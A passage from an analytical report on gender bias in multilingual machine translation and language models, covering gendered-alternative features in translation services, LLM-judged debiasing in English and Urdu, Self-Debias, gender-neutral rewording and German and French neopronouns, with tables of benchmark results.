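| Portuguese | 92.2% | 94.4% | 63.5% | 94.2% |
| Italian | 93.7% | 89.4% | 50.9% | 94.6% |
| French | 87.3% | 86.7% | 67.3% | 92.5% |
| German | 86.7% | 87.5% | 55.6% | 94.2% |
| Russian | 80.7% | 77.2% | 39.8% | 91.0% |

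The model was much better at recognising when to offer a choice than at reproducing the reference's masculine and feminine forms. Part of that gap probably comes from synonyms, such as *médico* where the reference has *doctor*. When the data-creation programs started from the reference translation, they reproduced 93 per cent of the Spanish choices. General translation quality fell by 0.3 to 0.7 BLEU points in every language except German and Spanish.

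This method and Google's 2018 design both change the model's weights, so neither is purely an output-level constraint. Both also still need a default. When Garg and colleagues needed a single translation to measure general quality, they used whichever form the model assigned a higher probability.

### Which languages the services cover

By 2026 the main services had announced choices of gender for only a few language pairs:

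| Service | Whole sentences | What the user gets |
|---|---|---|
| Google Translate | Turkish, Finnish, Hungarian and Persian into English; English into Spanish | Two versions |
| Bing Translator | English into Spanish, French and Italian | Two versions |
| Apple Translate | English into Spanish, French and Portuguese | A choice for each person |
| DeepL Clarify | Between English and German at launch | A question about the intended meaning |

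Google's, Microsoft's and Apple's announcements don't mention paired sentences into Hebrew, Hindi, Polish or Arabic, all of which mark gender on verbs too. Google's list may be incomplete, because its help page in June 2026 said that pairs were available for single words in "several" languages and for sentences in "fewer", without naming them. In October 2026, the gender category of Microsoft's translation blog still contained only the 2023 announcement. Apple's feature dates from iOS 17, and *Improving How Machine Translations Handle Grammatical Gender Ambiguity* lists three target languages. The news site 9to5Mac reported that Apple's app would support 30 languages and accents with iOS 27, including Hebrew for the first time.

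DeepL, a German translation company, asks the user instead of displaying every version. According to The Star's *DeepL announces interactive translation feature to 'clarify' context* (2025), the company's Clarify feature asks about gender references and other ambiguities, then adapts the grammar to the answer. DeepL's *Context matters! Introducing Clarify, your on-demand translation expert* mentions male, female and non-gendered German terms for "lawyer".

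Google has also announced a feature that offers several translations and lets users ask about them, but the announcement, *Get more context and understand translations more deeply with new AI-powered updates* (Sheets, 2026), does not mention gender. An earlier PhoneArena article, *This Google Translate upgrade could make languages way less awkward*, described a pre-release version that seemed to let users specify whether they were speaking to a man or a woman.

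### People and situations that pairs leave out

A masculine and a feminine version still leave out non-binary people. Google acknowledged this in 2018, and Apple lists non-binary identities and neutral forms as unsolved problems. A service translating into English can add a version with "they", and GPT-4 wrote these versions about as accurately as gendered ones when only pronouns had to change. Spanish and Italian have no equally established form. *Neo-GATE*, a test set described in *GFG -- Gender-Fair Generation* (2024), adds a third Italian translation with placeholders for new gender-neutral forms. A third option also increases the number of versions for n people from 2ⁿ to 3ⁿ, which is 27 for three people. Neutral rewording avoids this growth but has its own difficulties.

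Showing both versions also requires a user to choose between them. This suits a translation box, where a user reads one sentence and copies the version that fits. If a chatbot writes a Spanish letter that mentions the user and three colleagues, all of unknown gender, the letter has 16 possible versions. Letting the user choose once per person would reduce this to four decisions, if the system correctly tracks each person through the whole letter. Sentence-by-sentence tests such as GATE don't measure this tracking. An assistant that sends the letter itself would have to ask the user beforehand or use its default.

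Offering both versions is even harder in speech. Apple's *Use Live Translation on iPhone* describes a feature that plays a spoken translation to the other person on a call. If an English speaker says "I'm tired", a Spanish voice must normally say *cansado* or *cansada*. Reading out both versions of the sentence would take about twice as long and wouldn't tell the listener which is right. The app could ask for the speaker's gender before the call, but it can't predict which other people the speaker will mention.

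## Scoring and revising whole answers

A chatbot that writes a letter or a story can't ask the user about every person in it. A program can choose for the user if it can rate answers for fairness. Usually a second language model rates them, and the program either picks the highest-rated answer or requests a rewrite. An older method, Self-Debias, compares the generating model's own probabilities with and without a prompt that describes bias, so it needs no second model.

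None of these methods needs a list of gendered words or an inflection table, so in principle they should work in any language the models can write. The most detailed test outside English is in Urdu.

### Best-of-N and sequential refinement

Best-of-N selection returns the highest-scoring of N sampled answers. A score for fairness alone could reward nonsense, so the scoring model also rates utility, meaning how well the answer reads. The program combines the two:

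score = α × fairness + (1 − α) × utility

Suppose the task is to fill the gap in "The surgeon washed ___ hands", and α is 0.6. If the scorer gives "his" 0.3 for fairness and 1.0 for utility, "his" gets a total of 0.58. If "their" gets 1.0 and 0.8, its total is 0.92 and the program chooses it. But if all N samples are "his", the program has to return "his".

Sequential refinement tries to avoid that limit by telling the model what to change:

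1. The generating model writes an answer, and the scoring model rates it.
2. If the fairness rating reaches a threshold, the program stops.
3. Otherwise the scoring model writes a criticism, for example that "his" assumes surgeons are men.
4. The generating model revises its answer in response, and the scoring model rates the revision. The program keeps the revision if it beats the best score so far, then repeats from step 2 up to a fixed number of times.

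This is partly prompting, because the criticism becomes part of the model's input, but the program can reject a revision that scores worse.

### Two experiments in English and Urdu

Muneeb Ur Raheem Khan, of Lahore University of Management Sciences, tested both methods in two papers, the second under the name Raheem. Both experiments used sentences with one missing word. Best-of-N used eight samples, and the revision method allowed up to five revisions. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini did all the scoring. The papers call the fairness rating a "bias score", although 1 means entirely fair and 0 means as biased as possible.

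In the first experiment, Khan gave 200 English prompts and their Urdu translations to GPT-3.5 Turbo (*Mitigating Social Bias in English and Urdu Language Models*, December 2025).

| Method | English fairness | English utility | Urdu fairness | Urdu utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 0.953 | 0.985 | 0.755 | 0.850 |
| Best of 8 | 0.977 | 1.000 | 0.960 | 0.983 |
| Sequential refinement | 0.990 | about 0.99 | 0.975 | 0.883 |

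(The English utility score after refinement was calculated from the paper's combined scores.) Both methods nearly closed the fairness gap between the languages. Refinement made Urdu answers slightly fairer than best-of-N did, but it often introduced vague or generic words, which lowered the answers' utility. It took two to four rounds in Urdu and one or two in English. Khan concluded that best-of-N treated the two languages more equally.

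The second experiment, from May 2026, suggested the opposite. In *Decoding-Time Debiasing via Process Reward Models*, Raheem (2026) tested four models on 100 prompts per language, written to elicit stereotypes. Raheem also tested a "constitutional" method, in which the generating model checks its own word against eight written principles. Each cell in the table gives fairness, then utility.

| Model | Language | Single answer | Best of 8 | Sequential | Constitutional |
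|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | English | 0.522 / 0.954 | 0.573 / 0.989 | 0.916 / 0.988 | 0.759 / 0.994 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Urdu | 0.614 / 0.902 | 0.775 / 0.988 | 0.915 / 0.981 | 0.771 / 0.993 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | English | 0.557 / 0.960 | 0.521 / 0.938 | 0.920 / 0.977 | 0.567 / 0.923 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Urdu | 0.584 / 0.726 | 0.604 / 0.656 | 0.836 / 0.939 | 0.599 / 0.696 |
| Gemma 3 4B | English | 0.527 / 0.934 | 0.511 / 0.938 | 0.865 / 0.995 | 0.675 / 0.992 |
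| Gemma 3 4B | Urdu | 0.621 / 0.784 | 0.625 / 0.788 | 0.902 / 0.942 | 0.711 / 0.963 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | English | 0.532 / 0.839 | 0.510 / 0.910 | 0.883 / 0.971 | 0.653 / 0.970 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | Urdu | 0.592 / 0.542 | 0.613 / 0.619 | 0.888 / 0.914 | 0.704 / 0.839 |

Sequential refinement produced the fairest answers for every model in both languages. The English gains were 0.36 to 0.40 according to the paper's text, but 0.34 to 0.39 according to its table. The Urdu gains were smaller, at 0.25 to 0.30, mainly because the Urdu scores started higher. Refinement closed 71 to 82 per cent of the gap to a perfect score in English, and in Urdu it closed 73 to 78 per cent for three of the models and 61 per cent for Llama.

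Best-of-N slightly lowered fairness for the three small models in English, but not in Urdu. Raheem attributes the method's weak results to small models producing eight nearly identical candidates. That would explain small gains, but not lower scores. Llama's English answers got worse on both measures, which could not happen if the original answer had always been among the candidates and had kept its ratings. Either the original word was sometimes missing from the samples, or the scorer rated the same word inconsistently.

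The two papers' results also conflict on which language is more biased to begin with. Single answers were much fairer in English than in Urdu in the first paper (0.953 against 0.755), but slightly fairer in Urdu for all four models in the second. The papers used different generating models and prompts, so neither result is good evidence about Urdu in general.

### What the Urdu prompts test

Urdu has two grammatical genders, and many adjectives and verbs agree with nouns. But its third-person pronouns don't distinguish "he" from "she", and whether a verb shows a person's gender depends on the tense. According to *UrBLiMP*, a test of Urdu grammar for language models (Adeeba, Dillon and colleagues, 2025), the verb agrees with the subject in most tenses. In completed actions with an object, the subject takes the marker *ne* and the verb agrees with the object instead.

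"The surgeon washed his hands" and "The surgeon washed her hands" are the same sentence in Urdu, *sarjan ne apne haath dhoye*, because *apne* ("own") and the verb both agree with "hands". "The surgeon was washing his hands" ends in *dho raha tha* for a man and *dho rahi thi* for a woman. If an English prompt has a gap for the pronoun, the first translation has no gender choice to fill in. The second marks gender on two words at the end of the sentence, so a one-word gap isn't enough.

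One-word answers thus test grammatical agreement very little. At most, the model has to make its word agree with a sentence someone else wrote. In Raheem's typical template, a member of some group "is known for being" something, and many Urdu adjectives that fit, such as *mehnati* ("hardworking"), have the same form for men and women. The task doesn't test whether a model that changes one gendered word would also change the others.

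Few of the prompts concern gender. In the 2026 experiment, the 100 prompts per language cover eight categories of bias, so only about 12 concern gender. One prompt can change a 12-prompt average by 0.08. Khan lists gender among nine themes without saying how many prompts address it. The headline Urdu scores mostly reflect stereotypes about religion, race, disability, class and other topics, so a method could score well while handling gendered grammar badly.

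### Whether the scores are reliable

Neither paper asked people to rate the answers. In sequential refinement, GPT-4o-mini writes the criticism, accepts or rejects the revision and supplies the final score, so part of the improvement is built into the procedure. Keeping the best of several ratings also tends to raise the average even when the differences are random, but this can't be the main explanation, because best-of-N also kept the best of eight ratings and gained little or nothing with the small models. The criticisms evidently helped the models produce words that GPT-4o-mini rates as fair, but Urdu speakers might disagree with its ratings.

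Such ratings may be unreliable in Urdu. *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) gave model judges the same questions and answers in several languages and found much less consistent judgments in languages with little training data. Neither larger models nor multilingual training solved the problem. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) describes studies that never checked their judge, or checked it only across all languages combined. One study reported a correlation of 0.948 between its judge's grades and experts' grades for two languages combined, which could hide a weaker correlation in one of them.

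A scorer can also have its own gender bias. In *Watching the Watchers*, most of the translation-quality metrics scored masculine forms higher even when the context made the person's gender clear, and they mostly scored gendered forms higher than neutral ones. Khan's papers don't test whether GPT-4o-mini has such a bias in Urdu.

Weak Urdu ability might explain the higher starting scores in the 2026 experiment, but the pattern across models doesn't fit this well. Raheem suggests that models less confident in Urdu choose blander words, and *Bias Beyond English* (Zhou and Lu, 2025) attributes a low bias score for Qwen 2.5 in Thai to its poor grasp of the language. But GPT-4o-mini, which had by far the best Urdu utility, had a fairness advantage in Urdu over English (0.092) that was almost the same as Gemma's (0.094) and larger than Llama's or Qwen's.

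### From single words to longer texts

In the 2026 paper, the models also continued ten English prompts for 20 words. The program checked each new word before moving to the next, allowing up to three candidates and two revisions. GPT-4o-mini's fairness rose from 0.46 to about 0.65 with either sequential refinement or the constitutional method, and its utility stayed above 0.78. The small models lost much of their fluency, and Llama's utility fell to 0.14 under best-of-N.

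Three of the ten prompts concerned gender. In one, a new lead surgeon walks into the operating room and the nurses look to the surgeon. GPT-4o-mini continued with "him", and the text scored 0.30 for fairness. Sequential refinement changed this to "her", which scored 1.00. The less stereotypical gender gets the higher score, at least in this example, and a system that made every surgeon a woman could also get a perfect score.

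There was no Urdu version of this test, and the procedure relies on an assumption that suits English better. Checking every word takes a lot of computation, so the paper adds a filter that prompts the model to judge whether a word could reinforce a stereotype and skips the full procedure if the answer is no. The filter flagged 13 per cent of words with GPT-4o-mini but 95 per cent with Gemma, which defeated the purpose. It relies on function words such as "the" and "is" being neutral, but in Urdu the word for "was" can be the word that reveals a person's gender. The program can't go back to earlier words, so if it lets *raha* through and then changes *tha* to *thi*, it produces the ungrammatical *raha thi*.

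Small models may also miss such errors. The *UrBLiMP* test measures how often a model assigns a higher probability to a correct sentence than to an incorrect one. The instruction-tuned Gemma 3 4B did so 82 per cent of the time for subject–verb agreement and 77 per cent for noun–adjective agreement. People scored 96 and 97 per cent, and guessing would give 50.

A reviser with the complete text can change earlier words, but still has to keep track of each person. Adeeba, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual in Name Only?*, had GPT-5.1, Qwen-3-Max and DeepSeek-3.1 write 93 Urdu stories. All three models made grammatical errors, many of them in gender agreement. DeepSeek in particular sometimes introduced a woman and several sentences later gave her masculine verbs and adjectives.

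The researchers then asked GPT-5.5 to correct 15 of the stories. Its corrections matched about 90 per cent of the language errors that human annotators had marked, including errors of agreement between neighbouring words. It missed the cases where a character's gender changed over several sentences, partly because the researchers had told it to make minimal edits and not to rewrite whole sentences. Prompting the model to list the characters and check each one might work better.

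Grammar correction also doesn't affect the choice of characters. Men were the protagonists in 70 of the stories and women in 19, although the prompts didn't specify a gender. Every word in a story about a man can be correct and free of stereotypes, so a program that scores words or single stories can't detect the imbalance, which appears only across many stories.

### How Self-Debias works

Schick, Udupa and Schütze (2021), in *Self-Diagnosis and Self-Debiasing*, proposed a method that adjusts probabilities while the model writes. The program computes the next-word probabilities twice, once for the text as it stands and once with a sentence such as "The following text discriminates against people because of their gender" in front of it. For each word *w*, it takes the difference:

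Δ(*w*) = *p*(*w* | text) − *p*(*w* | bias prompt + text)

A negative difference means that the bias prompt makes the word more likely, which the method treats as a sign of bias. The program multiplies the probability of each such word by *e*^(λΔ(*w*)), leaves the other words alone, and then rescales all the probabilities to add up to one. The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty.

In the earlier example, a model continues "Do you want to meet" with "him" at probability 0.45, "her" at 0.15 and "them" at 0.20. Suppose the bias prompt raises "him" to 0.60 and lowers the probability of every other word. With λ = 10, the multiplier for "him" is *e*^(−1.5), or about 0.22. After rescaling, "him" falls to 0.15, while "her" rises to 0.23 and "them" to 0.31. With λ = 50, "him" would fall below 0.01.

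Self-Debias can therefore do little once a Spanish sentence has begun with *El*, because the masculine *cansado* is nearly certain with or without the bias prompt, and the difference between the two probabilities is close to zero. The method would have to act on *El* itself, which is one of the most common words in Spanish, and the bias prompt may not change its probability much.

In English, the method reduced gender bias modestly. Schick and colleagues used CrowS-Pairs, a set of paired sentences, and counted how often a model rated the more stereotypical sentence in a pair as more likely. The ideal is 50 per cent. For gender, the figure fell from 58.0 to 51.9 for BERT-base, from 55.3 to 54.2 for BERT-large and from 58.4 to 54.2 for RoBERTa. These are masked language models, which predict a hidden word in a sentence and are not designed to write answers.

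### Self-Debias in other languages

The method did worse in multilingual models. Vashishtha, Ahuja and Sitaram (2023), in *On Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Biases in Multilingual Settings*, tested three of them in English and six Indian languages. They filled sentence templates with male and female names and measured how often the models' suggestions for a missing word depended on the name's gender, from 0 (never) to 1 (always). Hindi needed two versions of templates such as "{PERSON} likes to {BLANK}", because the verb changes with the person's gender.

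The table shows scores before and after Self-Debias with a prompt in the language being tested. Hindi and Marathi have grammatical gender, but Bengali does not.

| Model | English | Bengali | Hindi | Marathi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-R | 0.78 → 0.82 | 0.94 → 0.94 | 0.83 → 0.89 | 0.86 → 0.88 |
| IndicBERT | 0.70 → 0.78 | 0.93 → 0.96 | 0.79 → 0.86 | 0.76 → 0.87 |
| mBERT | 0.88 → 0.88 | 0.93 → 0.98 | 0.87 → 0.86 | 0.71 → 0.82 |

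Bias mostly rose, both in languages with grammatical gender and in those without it. Grammatical gender might make the problem worse, since Marathi, which has it, had some of the largest increases. But bias in Bengali, which lacks it, started so close to 1 that it had little room to rise. English prompts gave similar or slightly worse results on average.

On another measure, Self-Debias reduced bias in all the single-language models that Vashishtha and colleagues tested except the Russian and Spanish ones. Both languages have grammatical gender, but so do German, Arabic and Portuguese, where the method helped. With the multilingual XLM-R, bias tended to rise on this measure too. The researchers left it to future work to explain why single-language and multilingual models differed.

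Liang, Zeng and colleagues found almost the opposite pattern in a newer study, *Multiple-Debias* (April 2026). They translated CrowS-Pairs and the bias prompts into German, Spanish, Chinese and Japanese. The gender scores below are distances from the ideal 50 per cent, so lower is better.

| Model | German | Spanish | Chinese | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mBERT | 8.48 | 4.26 | 2.50 | 3.58 |
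| mBERT with multilingual Self-Debias | 0.83 | 2.98 | 3.33 | 3.43 |
| XLM-R | 7.35 | 8.60 | 8.33 | 3.56 |
| XLM-R with multilingual Self-Debias | 2.11 | 1.86 | 11.67 | 2.71 |

The method helped most in German and Spanish, the two languages with grammatical gender, and made the Chinese scores worse. The Chinese scores change in steps of about 0.83, which suggests they are based on roughly 120 sentence pairs. If so, mBERT's increase comes from one pair and XLM-R's from four. The prompt's wording also mattered, because the original single-language version of Self-Debias left mBERT's German score almost unchanged at 8.46.

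Liang and colleagues also used the second measure from the Indian-language study, which compares the probabilities of sentences about men and women, with less favourable results. With XLM-R, Self-Debias had unstable effects in German and Chinese and did poorly in Spanish and Japanese. In *Investigating Bias in Multilingual Language Models*, Reusens, Borchert and colleagues (2023) suspected that grammatical gender influenced their results in German and French, but they tested methods that change the model, not Self-Debias. The results for Self-Debias vary more with the model and the measure than with whether a language has grammatical gender. Because all the multilingual tests used masked models, they don't show whether Self-Debias would keep a Spanish article, noun and adjective consistent when a model writes its own sentences.

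## Asking for neutral wording where grammar offers few neutral forms

Scoring programs and Self-Debias check for stereotypes. A more common demand, carried over from English, is that the model's wording not express a person's gender unless that gender is known. This is fairly easy in English, where "The doctor said they were tired" sounds normal to most readers. Spanish has no established equivalent of singular "they", and a new pronoun would still leave gender marked in *doctora* ("doctor") and *cansada* ("tired").

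Developers usually impose this rule through a prompt, which works only if neutral wording exists for the sentence and the model can produce it.

In *Gender-Neutral Machine Translation Strategies in Practice*, Dawkins, Nejadgholi and Lo (2025) argue that a translation should keep any ambiguity about gender in the source, because a guess may misgender someone. But in *A Multilingual, Culture-First Approach to Addressing Misgendering in LLM Applications*, Sitaram, de Wynter and colleagues (2025) also count it as misgendering when a system uses neutral language for a person whose preferred pronouns it has. A model asked for neutral wording therefore also has to recognise when to use it.

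### Ways to leave gender out

Doyen and Todirascu divide the alternatives to the masculine generic into two groups. The first, neutralisation, rewords the text with existing forms so that it doesn't express gender. The second makes the feminine visible next to the masculine. Some writers go further and use invented gender-neutral pronouns and endings.

| Method | Usual form | Alternative | Main cost |
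|---|---|---|---|
| Collective noun | French *les lecteurs assidus*, "the avid readers" | *le lectorat assidu*, "the avid readership" | Cannot refer to one person |
| Rephrasing | Italian *i pensionati*, "the pensioners" | *chi percepisce una pensione*, "those who receive a pension" | Longer |
| Paired form | Spanish *los ciudadanos*, "the citizens" | *los ciudadanos y las ciudadanas* | Longer, and covers only men and women |
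| Combined spelling | French *un professeur*, "a teacher" | *un·e professeur·e* | Non-standard, and hard to read aloud |
| New forms | German *der Tierarzt … er*, "the vet … he" | *dier Tierarzt\*in … xier* | Unfamiliar, with no agreed standard |

Using both masculine and feminine forms adds more words when other words in the sentence must agree with the noun. *El secretario estaba enojado*, "the secretary was angry", has four words. The paired version, *El secretario o la secretaria estaba enojado o enojada*, has nine, because the article, noun and adjective each appear in both forms.

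Neutralisation avoids this repetition but often changes the meaning. To keep the doctor's gender out of "The doctor was tired", a Spanish writer could write *Una persona del equipo médico estaba cansada*, "A person from the medical team was tired". The feminine *cansada* agrees with *persona*, whatever the person's gender, but the sentence no longer specifies a doctor. Collective nouns can be just as imprecise. Doyen and Todirascu's dictionary offers the French words for army, battalion, infantry and regiment as replacements for "soldiers", though these four words mean different things.

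Some Spanish sentences are easy to make neutral. An app can replace the greeting *Bienvenido* or *Bienvenida* with *Te damos la bienvenida* ("we welcome you"), which is natural and suits everyone. "I'm tired" is harder. *Siento cansancio* ("I feel tiredness") is grammatical, but few people would say it in conversation.

With new endings, writers can keep the original sentence structure. Some Italian writers replace the last vowel of *tutti* or *tutte* ("all") with the phonetic symbol schwa, giving *tuttə*. *GFG -- Gender-Fair Generation* calls such endings neomorphemes. Writers who use them must change every agreeing word, just as with an ordinary gender.

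### Recognising the need for neutral wording

The most detailed test of neutralisation uses mGeNTE, a set of parliamentary sentences that Savoldi and colleagues annotated for gendered words in Italian, Spanish, German and Greek. For each language, the set has 1,500 English sentences, half of which leave gender open and so need a neutral translation. The rest specify gender and need a gendered translation.

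Professional translators wrote a neutral version of every sentence, so the task is possible in these languages. For "Pensioners are in favour of strengthening criminal law", a German translator replaced *die Rentner* with *die Menschen in Rente*, "people in retirement". One of the Spanish versions begins *Hay pensionistas que*, "There are pensioners who", which turns a claim about pensioners in general into a claim about some of them.

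For comparison, the translators also neutralised sentences that should have kept their gender. In one, the speaker says that "we women" suffer most in war zones. An Italian version replaces "we women" with "people like me", and a Spanish one replaces it with "people of feminine gender". Both show why a blanket ban on gendered wording is a bad rule.

Neutral versions of the same sentence vary widely. Three translators per language each rewrote the same 200 sentences, and their versions were identical in only 9 to 15 per cent of cases, depending on the language. A program therefore can't score a model's output by comparing it with one correct answer.

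Savoldi and colleagues tested five open models: Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion, Qwen 2.5 with 72 billion, Gemma 2 with 9 billion and Phi 4 with 14 billion. Each model first wrote a label, "Gendered" or "Neutral", to classify the English sentence, and then translated it. The prompt always contained a description of the task and four worked examples, two of each kind. The researchers tried it in four versions, with or without two further parts:

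- an opening line that calls the model a translator specialised in gender-neutral language
- guidelines that recommend neutral synonyms, collective nouns and rephrasing, and rule out masculine generics, paired forms and new endings

An earlier study, *A Prompt Response to the Demand for Automatic Gender-Neutral Translation* (2024), gave GPT similar instructions for Italian. It used only sentences that needed a neutral translation, so a model that neutralised everything would have done well. In mGeNTE, that model would fail on half the sentences.

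The models were good at assigning the labels. The table gives their macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two labels, where 1 is perfect. The last column also includes German.

| Model | Italian | Spanish | Greek | Average of all four languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
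| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Phi 4 14B | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.88 |

### Writing the neutral translation

The translations were much less reliable than the labels. When the English sentence stated a gender, the models consistently expressed it correctly. When it did not, they often labelled the sentence "Neutral" and then wrote a gendered translation. For many model-language pairs, the translation after a "Neutral" label was neutral less often than chance would predict. Only Qwen's Spanish and German translations and Phi's German translations matched the labels more consistently.

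GPT-4o judged whether the translations were neutral. On 1,000 translations that people had also classified, it was right 92 per cent of the time overall, with 96 per cent in Spanish, 92 in Italian and 89 in both German and Greek. Errors of that size can't explain such a large gap. The criterion was strict, however. A translation counted as neutral only if it contained no gendered reference to a person, so a model that neutralised two words and missed a third got no credit.

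This strictness may partly explain the differences between languages. German had the fewest gendered words in the ambiguous sentences, so a German translation had fewer places to fail. Savoldi and colleagues suggest that German also did better because inclusive language is more widespread in it. Italian and Greek had the lowest rates of neutral translation. Greek translations were worse in general, but Italian ones scored 0.95 for overall quality, the same as Spanish, so poor translation quality does not explain Italian's low rate.

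Larger models usually did better and gained the most from more detailed prompts. Qwen wrote the most neutral translations, although Llama 3.3 70B was better at labelling. Llama 3.3 70B was no better at neutral translation than the small models without the opening line and the guidelines in its prompt. All five models date from 2024, and frontier models of late 2026 may have closed much of the gap.

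The researchers also used a hard output constraint for one part of the task. During decoding, a program restricted each answer to a label followed by a translation. This format can require the label "Neutral", but it can't specify what makes a German sentence neutral.

### What the label contributed

To find out why the labels and translations disagreed, Savoldi and colleagues measured how much each part of the prompt influenced Qwen's output. A model represents each input token as a list of numbers, *e*ᵢ. The researchers added up the model's scores for the tokens in a stretch of output to get a total *L*, and calculated how *L* would respond to small changes in *e*ᵢ:

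contribution of token *i* = | *e*ᵢ · ∂*L*/∂*e*ᵢ |

They then counted how often each part of the prompt supplied one of the ten most influential tokens.

The task description had by far the most influence on the label. The English sentence had little influence when it left the gender open, and somewhat more when it contained words such as "he" or "her". The researchers infer that Qwen checks for these words and defaults to the neutral label if it finds none. Checking for a few English words is much easier than rewriting an Italian sentence, and it works well here because the ambiguous sentences contain no such words by design.

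The neutral translations among the worked examples, the guidelines and the task description contributed most to the translation. The label "Neutral" contributed about as much when a gendered translation followed as when a neutral one did, so Qwen's correct label is of little use for predicting what it will write next. The analysis covers only one model. It also measures contributions to whole translations, where most words have nothing to do with gender, so it could have missed a stronger effect on the few words that do.

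### Instructions written for each language

General instructions may fail because they don't tell the model which neutral forms a language has. Sitaram and colleagues, mostly at Microsoft, wrote separate prompt rules for 42 languages and dialects. They started from the company's style guides and asked ten native speakers per language how far they agreed with them, on a scale from 1 to 5. The average score was 4.7 for English, 3.7 for German in Germany, 3.8 for German in Switzerland, and 3.4 for Hebrew. They then revised the rules in response to the speakers' comments.

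The German rules, for instance, recommend plural nouns such as *Personen* and nouns ending in *-kraft* or *-personal*, which refer to workers or staff without specifying gender. The rules also advise against inventing words that sound unnatural.

GPT-4o then summarised 20 invented meetings in each of 27 languages, with and without the rules, and three native speakers per language rated the summaries. The share of summaries that assumed a gender the transcript did not state fell from 70 per cent without the rules to 24 per cent with them. The share that gave someone the wrong gender fell from 26 to 14 per cent, and average quality rose from 1.7 to 1.8 out of 2.

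These results are more encouraging than those from mGeNTE, perhaps because a model can choose its own sentences when it writes a summary but has to convey what the source contains when it translates. But the averages combine languages with grammatical gender, such as Spanish, and genderless ones, such as Turkish and Finnish, so they don't show how well the rules work where grammar offers the fewest neutral forms.

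With the rules, assumptions about gender became less common in 96 per cent of the languages, but outright mistakes became less common in only 54 per cent. In Spanish, Russian, Ukrainian and Hungarian, human raters found slightly more mistakes with the rules than without them. Automatic ratings from GPT-4o showed fewer mistakes in all four, so a developer who relied on them would have missed the increase.

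### New pronouns in German

Inventing a pronoun avoids rephrasing, but the model has to learn the pronoun and its forms. German speakers who use *xier* in place of *er* or *sie* use *xien* as the direct object and *xiem* as the indirect object. Another new pronoun, *en*, has the forms *en* and *em*.

*GRUFF* tests whether models use the right pronoun for a person. In one example, a female vet (*die Tierärztin*) says that ___ doesn't work at weekends, and the correct pronoun is *sie*. The researchers filled each gap with all four pronouns in turn and took the version with the highest average probability per token as the model's answer. They tested four masked models, such as BERT, and three Llama 3 models on sentences about 60 occupations.

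The models almost always chose the matching pronoun when the article and noun were masculine or feminine, even without an earlier sentence showing which pronoun the person uses. With a gender-neutral article and noun, such as *dier Tierarzt\*in*, they almost never chose a new pronoun, although the researchers accepted either *xier* or *en*. The models could repeat a new pronoun if an introductory sentence contained it.

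The models' accuracy fell sharply for every pronoun when the next sentence described the vet's client with a different pronoun. Depending on the model, 57 to 86 per cent of the errors consisted of using the client's pronoun for the vet. German speakers who filled the gaps in 600 of these texts made no mistakes.

Accuracy averaged 67 per cent for *er*, 63 per cent for *sie*, 67 per cent for *xier* and 23 per cent for *en* over texts with up to five sentences about the second person. Results varied much more for *xier* than for *er* and *sie*. Accuracy for *en* stayed low when the researchers paired it with a different kind of gender-neutral noun. They suspect that the models confuse *en* with the many German words that contain the same letters, including most infinitives. If so, a pronoun's spelling affects how well a model can use it, and *xier* benefits from not resembling any other German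 word.

The small difference between how models handled *er* and *sie* was not statistically significant, whereas an earlier English test found that models handled "he" significantly better than "she". The extra gender marking in German seems to help, because the article and noun mark the same gender as the pronoun, but it also makes it harder for a writer to leave gender out.

*GRUFF* forced the models to choose among four pronouns, so it doesn't show whether they would write *xier* unprompted or avoid a pronoun. Some non-binary German speakers use no pronoun or prefer *dey*, but *GRUFF* included neither option.

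A neutral form does not guarantee that a model will continue neutrally. *Adapting Psycholinguistic Research for LLMs* (2025) reports that a German model was much more likely to continue with masculine references whatever form came first, although inclusive forms raised the probability of feminine and neutral references.

### New forms in French

French speakers have not settled on one set of new forms either. *FairTranslate* (Jourdan, Chevalier and Favre, 2025) lists *iel*, *al* and *ul* as pronouns and several ways of writing "teacher", including *enseignant.e*, *enseignant-e* and *enseignantE*. Its test uses *iel* and forms with a full stop. When the English later uses "their" for the dietitian, "This dietitian is known" becomes *Ce.tte diététicien.ne est reconnu.e*, where three of the four words combine masculine and feminine forms.

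The set contains 806 sentences about 62 occupations, each in a masculine, a feminine and an inclusive version. Four open models translated the English into French. The researchers compared a plain request with a "moral" prompt, which describes the model as free of gender bias and LGBTQA+ friendly, and a "linguistic" prompt, which lists inclusive French forms. The table shows how many of the 806 inclusive sentences were translated with at least one such form.

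| Model | Plain request | Moral prompt | Linguistic prompt | Both prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 5 | 9 | 29 | 49 |
| Mistral 7B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 | 4 | 10 | 42 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0 | 19 | 12 | 86 |

Even the best result is below 11 per cent, but the test somewhat understates the models' performance. For each occupation, 5 of the 13 inclusive sentences contain no pronoun or other sign of gender in English. For example, "An engineer works at an industrial site" appears three times, with one masculine, one feminine and one inclusive reference translation, so no translator could know which was wanted. Only 496 of the 806 sentences contain a cue such as "they" or "their". The best result, 86 sentences, would be 17 per cent of those.

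The linguistic prompt also tells models to use the inclusive forms "only if explicitly requested". The researchers had to add a sentence telling the models to use the ordinary masculine or feminine otherwise, because the models had started to make everything neutral. A model could reasonably have read this as a reason to avoid *iel*. The count also includes only new and combined forms, so it would miss a translation that avoided gender by rephrasing.

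In a separate check of 246 English sentences with singular "they", Gemma mostly wrote a French plural, usually the masculine *ils*. The prompts reduced this, but nearly half of the translations were still plural. Some of the English sentences allow a plural reading, though the researchers consider them a minority. If a model interprets "they" as plural, it can't choose the right French pronoun, even when its prompt lists inclusive forms.

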